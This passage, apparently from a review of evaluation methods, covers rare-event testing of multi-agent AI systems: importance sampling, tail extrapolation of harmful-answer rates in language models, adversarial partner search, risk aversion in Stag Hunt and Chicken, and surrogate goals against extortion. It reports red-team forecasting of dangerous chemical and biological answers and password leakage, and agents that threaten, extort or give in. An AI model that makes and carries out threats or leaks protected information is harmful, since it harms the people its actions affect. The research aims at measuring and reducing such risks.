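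where $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. If the test uses a state 100 times too often, each failure from it counts for one hundredth. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average over many evaluations. If $f(x)$ is the true chance of failure from state $x$, that state contributes on average

$$Q(x) \times \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \times f(x) = P(x)f(x),$$

which is its share of the true failure rate. $Q$ cancels, provided that it is never zero for a state from which the agent can fail.

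Suppose two agents start beside the same last patch of apples in one episode out of 1,000, and ruin each other in 10% of those episodes. If they never fight otherwise, the true rate is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A thousand ordinary episodes would have a 90% chance of containing no fight at all. The evaluator instead starts half of the 1,000 episodes beside the last patch. About 50 end in a fight, and each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

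$$\frac{50 \times 0.002}{1{,}000} = 0.0001.$$

Its standard error is about 14% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need more than 500,000 episodes to be as precise.

The method works less well if the evaluator has overlooked a cause of conflict. Suppose the agents also ruin each other in one of every 100,000 episodes that start elsewhere, which raises the true rate to about 0.00011. The 500 test episodes that start elsewhere have a 99.5% chance of containing no such fight, in which case the estimate stays near 0.0001. If one occurs, its weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, raises the estimate to about 0.0021. The estimate is still right on average, but almost every evaluation is slightly too low and a few are about 20 times too high.

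Estimating a rate is harder than finding a failure because the test has to cover every important way to fail. Uesato and colleagues counted the episodes needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. Their importance sampling method needed 15,000 episodes on the humanoid, compared with 510,000 for random testing, and 750 in the driving task, compared with 11,000. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are much smaller than the speed-ups for finding one failure, but they are still enough to change a decision. In a comparison of 50 humanoids from different stages of training, random testing found no failure in 36 of them and so could not rank those 36. Selecting by importance sampling gave one that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

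Including some ordinary episodes in testing gives every scenario some chance of selection, which helps protect against overlooked causes. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) does this in tests of the Go2 robot, which failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, ordinary testing alone would need about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

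A disaster may also depend on an agent's own random choices during the episode, so that it can't be predicted from the starting state. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the model's weights to make a chosen event more common, then correcting for the change. The paper tests the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and on more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of one in a billion. An evaluator could use the same idea to make an agent carry out its threats more often during testing and still estimate how often the original agent would.

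### Extrapolating from the tail

Importance sampling has to cause failures to count them. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe, even during an evaluation. The danger hardly matters in a simulated orchard, but it would matter for agents that control real equipment.

Extrapolation needs no failures, only a score for how close each test came to one. Jones and colleagues used the probability $p$ that a prompt draws a particular harmful answer from a language model, which they could often compute directly from the model. They converted each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, because the highest scores then tend to follow a straight line:

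$$\ln(\text{share of prompts that score above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended the line to rarer prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of drawing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Those chances are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

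| Number of prompts | Typical risk from the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | $10^{-6}$, or 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | $10^{-4}$, or 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7% |

A developer could learn from 1,000 harmless replies that a wider release would probably include a prompt with a substantial chance of causing harm.

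Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Their forecasts of the most dangerous prompt's risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. These tests drew the small and large samples from the same source, so they did not include a change in users or an attacker who adapted to the model.

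The method did worse on real user prompts marked as toxic. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest chance that a reply would open with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. Such a forecast can fail because the line bends beyond the last measured score, or because the larger sample contains a rare kind of prompt that the small one lacks. More elaborate curve-fitting can't solve the second problem if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

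Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the models. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the highest risks in the large set from the small one, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. They tried this in two settings built to include rare dangers: a game in which a language model had to keep a password secret, and a grid that an agent had to cross, where about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The squared forecast error on new tasks fell by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 on the grid. On the grid, however, training the agent only to earn more reward reduced the error by a factor of 15. The new method did better there only after a further correction to the forecasts, which brought the factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for reward training.

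An accurate forecast is not evidence that a model is safe, because a model can become easier to forecast by becoming uniformly dangerous. The main method therefore blocks adjustments that would raise a risk score. In a version without that block, which also kept the same split throughout, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The first training runs on toxic prompts ruined the models' replies. Later runs that changed the models as little as possible kept the replies normal and cut the forecast error by a factor of 3.2. A first attempt with a model of 8 billion parameters reduced the error by a factor of only 1.44, although a longer run with a harder version of the game did much better.

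### When the starting state includes another agent

Two agents can start from the same positions and either share the orchard or destroy it, depending on which agents are paired. A test case for conflict therefore has to specify the partner as well as the positions. It might also specify what the partner demands, such as half the orchard or nine-tenths of it, and each agent's false beliefs about the other's strength. The search covers all of these variables, and the importance sampling weights depend on how common each combination is.

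Research on self-driving cars provides the best worked examples, because most of the danger comes from other drivers. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, trained neural networks to imitate drivers recorded on a highway. They then searched over the networks' weights and the cars' starting positions and speeds. The search favored scenarios in which other cars boxed in the tested car and the cars behind it went about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling.

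Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reduced the number of test drives much further by interfering less. In their highway simulation, the surrounding cars nearly always drive as recorded drivers did, but at critical moments one of them becomes more likely to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The search altered fewer than 2% of nearby cars' moves. For the safer of two tested cars, accidents rose from about one in 6 million short drives to nearly one in 20, and the weights corrected for this increase when estimating the ordinary rate. The tests needed about 500 times fewer drives for one car and 6,000 times fewer for the other.

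An episode's weight is the product of the weights of its altered moves. If a search doubles the probability of each of 20 moves in an episode, a fight in that episode has a weight of $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. If it halves the probability of each move instead, the weight is about a million, and a few such episodes could dominate the estimate. Agents in the orchard act for 1,000 steps, so an evaluator would do better to change only the moves that matter, such as the reply to a demand.

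Evaluators also need a way to guess which pairings are dangerous. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found an easily computed signal for agents that share a reward. Each agent has learned to predict its return from a starting state. Because the reward is shared, the predictions should agree, so a large gap suggests that the agents expect different things to happen. In one communication task, choosing tests with this signal and an evolutionary search raised the share of tests that produced failures from 5% to 18%.

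Their results also include a coin-collecting game, where the same combination chose test episodes with a 29% higher average reward than random ones, yet the share of very low returns rose from 8.6% to 25%. The chosen episodes were more extreme in both directions. Someone judging the search by average reward would have concluded that it had found easy cases.

Agents in a dispute have different rewards, so their predictions need not match. A comparable warning sign might be two agents that each expect to get most of the same patch, since at least one of them must be wrong. Nobody appears to have tested this sign, and it would miss disputes that develop later. Gross and colleagues' signal has the same limitation because it uses only information from the start of an episode. It did not help in a game where the agents' starting positions explained 0.4% of the variation in reward.

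### Early fights and later ones

The failure predictor works only if weak agents fail in similar ways to the finished one, a limit that Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. This limit is more serious for conflict than for balance. A half-trained humanoid and a well-trained one both fall because they lose their footing. But in Perolat and colleagues' orchard, the early hits were more or less random, and agents learned only later to shoot rivals when apples were scarce. A predictor trained on the early fights would pick out places where agents bump into each other, however many apples were left.

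The usefulness of Gross and colleagues' warning signal also depended on the stage of training. In one task, the signal selected failures less often than chance when the agents were only partly trained, but it became useful again once they were fully trained. An evaluator should therefore include fights from the latest agents that still fight often enough to provide useful examples, and keep a good share of ordinary episodes in case the causes of fights have changed.

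### Whose partners, and will they stay the same?

O'Kelly and colleagues stress that an accident rate is meaningful only if the evaluator can estimate how other drivers behave. Feng and colleagues could use one of the world's largest collections of driving data, from a programme that covered 34.9 million miles. There is no such record of how future AI agents will bargain, so somebody has to choose the mix of partners to test against.

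The choice of partner mix can matter more than anything the evaluator measures. In the earlier example of agents that fought far more often with strangers than with familiar partners, making a tenth of the partners strangers raised the expected loss almost 11-fold. Evaluators can publish the conflict rate for each kind of partner so that readers can apply their own mix.

The mix of partners may also change because of the agent under test. If it usually gives in to threats, other agents that learn from experience will threaten it more. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) explains that a common form of importance sampling in teams assumes that teammates' choices in a given state don't depend on the tested agent's policy and don't change between data collection and later use. A simulator can handle partners that react within an episode, because their policies already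 include those reactions, but it can't correct for later changes to those policies. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* notes, about its own traffic model, that even human drivers may behave differently around a self-driving car. An evaluator could let the partners keep learning against the tested agent and then estimate the rate again.

Extrapolation has the same weakness. The evaluator replays each combination of start and partner many times to score it, then extends a line through the highest scores. In Chicken, LOLA scored near-perfectly against simple learners but crashed often against another LOLA agent, and extending a line through the first set of scores would not have predicted those crashes.

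### Possible, likely and worst-case conflict

An evaluator needs one search to find out whether a ruinous conflict can happen at all, another to estimate how often it happens with plausible partners, and a third to find out how bad it gets with the worst partner.

One example is enough to show that conflict can happen, so the evaluator can search as aggressively as possible and ignore importance weights. But Jones and colleagues warn that optimization can find behavior too rare ever to occur in practice, and can also miss behavior by searching in the wrong place. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence of safety. To estimate how often conflict happens, the evaluator can use importance sampling or extrapolation with a stated mix of partners.

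The worst partner is the easiest to find, but it usually reveals the least about the agent being tested. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that other drivers can cause a crash with any car, however well it drives. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) showed the same thing with learning agents in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. In a game where two players earn rewards by collecting matching coins, they trained a partner only to minimize the tested agent's reward. The partner collected nothing. All seven kinds of agent they tested scored zero, including some that had scored 0.98 in training, so the result could not distinguish fragile agents from robust ones.

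Requiring the partner to be rational gave more useful results, meaning that its policy had to be the best reply to at least one policy another player might use. In a cooking game, an agent that scored 240 with its training partner scored only 4.6 with a partner found this way. The agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, and the new partner went counterclockwise. That partner would have worked well with somebody else, so the low score revealed a real weakness in the agent.

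The result of a search depends on how it chooses among rational partners. In the coin game, an agent trained with copies of itself scored 0.96 against a partner chosen to lower its reward, but 0.16 against one chosen to make it do much worse than another agent could have done with the same partner. An evaluator who ran only the first search would have concluded that the agent was robust.

The rationality requirement still allows policies that make threats. For example, an agent might demand the whole patch and wreck it if the other side refuses. This policy is a best reply to a partner that always gives in, because the agent never has to carry out the threat. The search can therefore pair it with an agent that refuses, and so find a case where the first agent carries out its threat.

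*ROTATE* (2025) treats the same gap as a flaw, since a partner can be a best reply to some agent and still sabotage the game in situations the two would never reach. It therefore requires that, from every situation the tested agent encounters, the partner could still do reasonably well with some agent. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) restricts the search further, to partners generated by a model of cooperative play. Both rules make sense for training good teammates, but in a test for conflict they could exclude the partner the evaluator is trying to find, one that carries out its threat.

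## Should agents also be trained on the worst episodes?

Evaluators who can measure the worst episodes may want developers to train agents to avoid them. Developers could penalize variable returns, or have each agent maximize its average return over its worst tenth of episodes. When Tetteh and Fleming tried stricter training on robots that worked alone, it often reduced the average return without improving the worst episodes. When agents interact, changing how one agent handles risk also changes how it treats its partners, and they may respond by changing their own behavior.

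### When cooperation is the gamble

In the *Stag Hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version where each hunter gets 5 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone loses 5.

If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag returns $5q - 5(1-q) = 10q - 5$ on average. A risk-neutral hunter hunts stag if that average is at least 2, so it needs to be at least 70% sure that its partner will hunt stag too.

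Now suppose the hunter subtracts $\beta$ standard deviations from the mean of each option. The return from hare never varies, so it stays at 2. The return from stag is either 5 or −5, which has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The hunter is indifferent when

$$10q - 5 - 10\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)} = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 0.7 + \beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

For other payoffs, $(r_h - r_s)/(r_c - r_s)$ replaces 0.7, where $r_c$ is the return from hunting stag together, $r_h$ from hunting hare and $r_s$ from hunting stag alone. (The published formula also divides the last term by $r_c - r_s$, but its derivation doesn't support that step.) When this ratio is 0.7, the hunter needs to be 74.4% sure that its partner will hunt stag if $\beta = 0.1$, and 93.9% sure if $\beta = 1$. The penalty was meant to protect the agent from unreliable partners, but it also makes the agent give up on partners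 reliable enough to be worth trusting.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a Stag Hunt on a grid. The most risk-averse pairs hunted hare and earned about 20 per episode, while the least risk-averse hunted stag and earned about 60. When the researchers made one partner act erratically, the hare hunters kept a larger share of their return than the stag hunters did. But the stag hunters would have had to lose two-thirds of their return to earn as little as the hare hunters did in normal play.

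### Learning less from an erratic partner

Ganguly and colleagues propose leaving the returns alone and changing how strongly the agent learns from them. Their algorithm, RATTL (Robust Adaptive Trust-Region Learning), keeps a running estimate $\hat{p}$ of how often the partner cooperates. After each stag hunt, it multiplies the usual adjustment to the policy by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \beta\,\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}.$$

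With $\beta = 1$, the agent makes the full adjustment if its partner always cooperates, but only 80% of it if the partner cooperates half the time. A single failure to cooperate by an erratic partner is therefore less likely to make the agent stop choosing stag.

In one test, the partner's strategy changed at random and the researchers added heavy noise to it. RATTL chose stag more than 92% of the time, compared with about 75% for PPO, a standard learning algorithm. A version that amplified the adjustments instead of damping them chose stag only about 10% of the time.

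The theory behind the remedy is less well supported than this result. Under the paper's formula, setting $\beta = 1$ lowers the trust needed in this game only from 70% to about 68%, but the paper's table lists 58%. Ganguly and colleagues also argue that risk-neutral learners eventually stop cooperating, yet in a separate experiment with 40% partner noise, they still cooperated more than 90% of the time, while risk-averse learners fell to about 50%. Steady cooperation can also be bad for the agent. With the payoffs above, hunting stag with a partner that cooperates half the time returns 0 on average, compared with 2 for hunting hare.

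Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, go further and train agents to favor risk. In their grid game, the most rewarding meeting place carries a penalty of 10 if one agent strays from it. Risk-neutral agents mostly stayed at a safer, less rewarding place, while risk-seeking agents mostly chose the most rewarding one. In a second task, where two agents had to balance a ball together, risk-seeking agents did only slightly better, with a mean return of 169.2 compared with 167.1 for ordinary learners. The agents in both tasks shared one reward, so neither could gain by exploiting the other's willingness to take risks.

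### When aggression is the gamble

In Chicken, the risky choice is to go straight. If a crash costs each driver 10 and the other driver goes straight with probability $q$, the two choices compare as follows, with $s = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$:

| Choice | Possible payoffs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 or −1 | $-q$ | $s$ |
| Go straight | 1 or −10 | $1 - 11q$ | $11s$ |

Without a penalty, the choices are equally good at $q = 10\%$, the mixed equilibrium found earlier. If both drivers subtract 0.1 standard deviations, the condition becomes

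$$-q - 0.1s = 1 - 11q - 1.1s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 0.1 - 0.1\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

The solution is about 7.4%. The chance of a crash is the square of this probability, so it falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The same penalty has a larger effect when crashes are worse. If the loss from a crash is 100, the penalty makes crashes nearly seven times rarer.

The penalty's direct effect in both games is to make an agent require more certainty before it takes the risky action. A stag hunter must be 74.4% sure that its partner will cooperate, up from 70%. Before going straight, a driver must be 92.6% sure that the other will swerve, up from 90%. Risk aversion therefore discourages cooperation in the Stag Hunt and aggression in Chicken.

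The calculation for Chicken compares two fixed actions, so 7.4% is best read as the share of drivers in a population who always go straight. A driver who also counted its own random choice as a risk would prefer to stick to one action. *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (2015) cites games that have no equilibrium when players evaluate risk in certain ways.

Risk aversion can also encourage cooperation when a partner might stop working. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games where agents share a reward but each is penalized for its own effort. An agent that leaves the work to its partner loses the most if the partner stops, so a risk-averse agent does more of the work itself.

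In one of their examples, two robots push an object toward a target that takes 1 unit of force to reach. Risk-neutral robots each push with a force of 1/3, because each robot's cost includes its own effort but not the other's. With moderate risk aversion, each pushes with 0.4, and the average cost per robot, counting both effort and the distance left to cover, falls from 0.111 to 0.1 (excluding a constant cost from random variation). With stronger risk aversion, each pushes with 0.5 and the object reaches the target, but the cost rises to 0.125. Qu and colleagues also found games in which risk aversion lowered performance.

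### What caution costs against a threat

The improvement in Chicken depended on the assumption that both drivers were equally cautious. If B knows that A always swerves, B can go straight every time. There are then no crashes, but A always gets a lower payoff than B.

In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) saw a similar division arise without any difference in caution. They trained two agents to cross a grid, with a large penalty for colliding. One learned to go straight to its goal, and the other learned to step aside or wait. Their starting positions were symmetric, so the roles depended on which agent happened to reach its goal first.

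Stubborn opponents can exploit risk-neutral agents too. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated Chicken with the same payoffs as above. Some learners were risk-neutral, while others gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, a common model of human loss aversion. Neither kind had a clear advantage, but both gave way to a player that never learned and always went straight, expecting its opponent to swerve. When two of these players faced each other, they crashed in every round.

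Aversion to bad outcomes can make an agent much easier to extort. In Clifton's model, the Target loses 5 by giving in and 10 if it refuses and the Threatener carries out the threat. A risk-neutral Target gives in only if the Threatener would carry out more than half of refused threats. Now suppose the Target judges each option by the average of its worst tenth of outcomes. If the Threatener would carry out 5% of refused threats, the Target loses 10 in half of that worst tenth and nothing in the other half. The average loss is 5, the same as for giving in, so the Target gives in to any Threatener that would carry out more than 5% of refused threats.

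Applying the same rules to all three games gives:

| What the agent maximizes | Trust needed to hunt stag | Chance of going straight in Chicken | Chance of a crash | Chance of execution above which the Target gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70% | 10% | 1% | 50% |
| Mean minus 0.1 standard deviations | 74% | 7.4% | 0.5% | 45% |
| Average of the worst tenth | 97% | 1% | 0.01% | 5% |

Training on the worst tenth of episodes would make crashes a hundred times rarer. But the agents would stop hunting stag with any partner that failed to cooperate more than 3% of the time. A Threatener could also extort them with threats it would rarely carry out. An evaluator might miss the extortion, because a Target that always gives in keeps the event rate at zero and leaves the collective return unchanged.

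Bargaining theory suggests the same conclusion. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) cites work by the economist Alvin Roth for the general finding that risk-averse negotiators are at a disadvantage. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024), language models with disagreeable personalities bargained with agreeable ones over $100. The disagreeable models won an average of $67 when they played first and $59 when they played second. But these averages exclude talks that collapsed, and low agreeableness led to many collapses.

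### Making the threat harmless

Refusing every threat would protect an agent from extortion only if threateners stopped trying. A *surrogate goal* is meant to limit the damage when a threat fails. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) use the example of Bob, a businessman whose AI agent makes decisions for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, both she and Bob lose.

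Bob therefore tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, so she loses nothing by switching. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob is unharmed.

This works only if Alice believes that the agent really cares about the burned money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of real harm, but if Alice ignored the surrogate goal, the agent could then refuse harmful threats more often. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore tested the version in which the agent treats both threats alike.

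They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They measured how often each model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change, and how closely its response to the money-burning threat matched that rate afterward. They compared four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
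- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one, and respond to the translation in a fresh context.
- A variant of that procedure used a model with extra training in translation.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the desired responses.

Fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, the three-step procedure did almost as well, and the single prompt did much worse. The fresh context matters because a model may be less likely to give in to a threat if its context shows that the threat is harmless.

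The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where the model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat, the procedure changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%. The figure for fine-tuned models was about 9%, which suggests that some of them had started to protect money for its own sake.

The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. They could only give in or refuse, and no live opponent chose which threat to make. The experiment shows that developers can make a model treat the two threats similarly, but not that real threateners would switch to the harmless one.

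Surrogate goals also complicate measurement. With the numbers from Clifton's model, the losses from an executed threat would be:

| | Ordinary threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's loss | 2 | 2 |
| Loss in the agent's own reward | 10 | 10 |
| Loss to the people it represents | 10 | 0 |

The agent's reward falls by 10 in both cases, because it must give both threats equal weight. Collective return and CVaR computed from the agents' rewards would therefore show no benefit, even if every executed threat had become harmless to the people the agent represents. Evaluators need to log the harm to those people separately and use it to decide which episodes count as catastrophic.

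However, developers should not train the agent on that log. The agent would learn that burned money costs its owner nothing and would stop giving in to threats to burn it, so threateners would go back to threats that do real harm.
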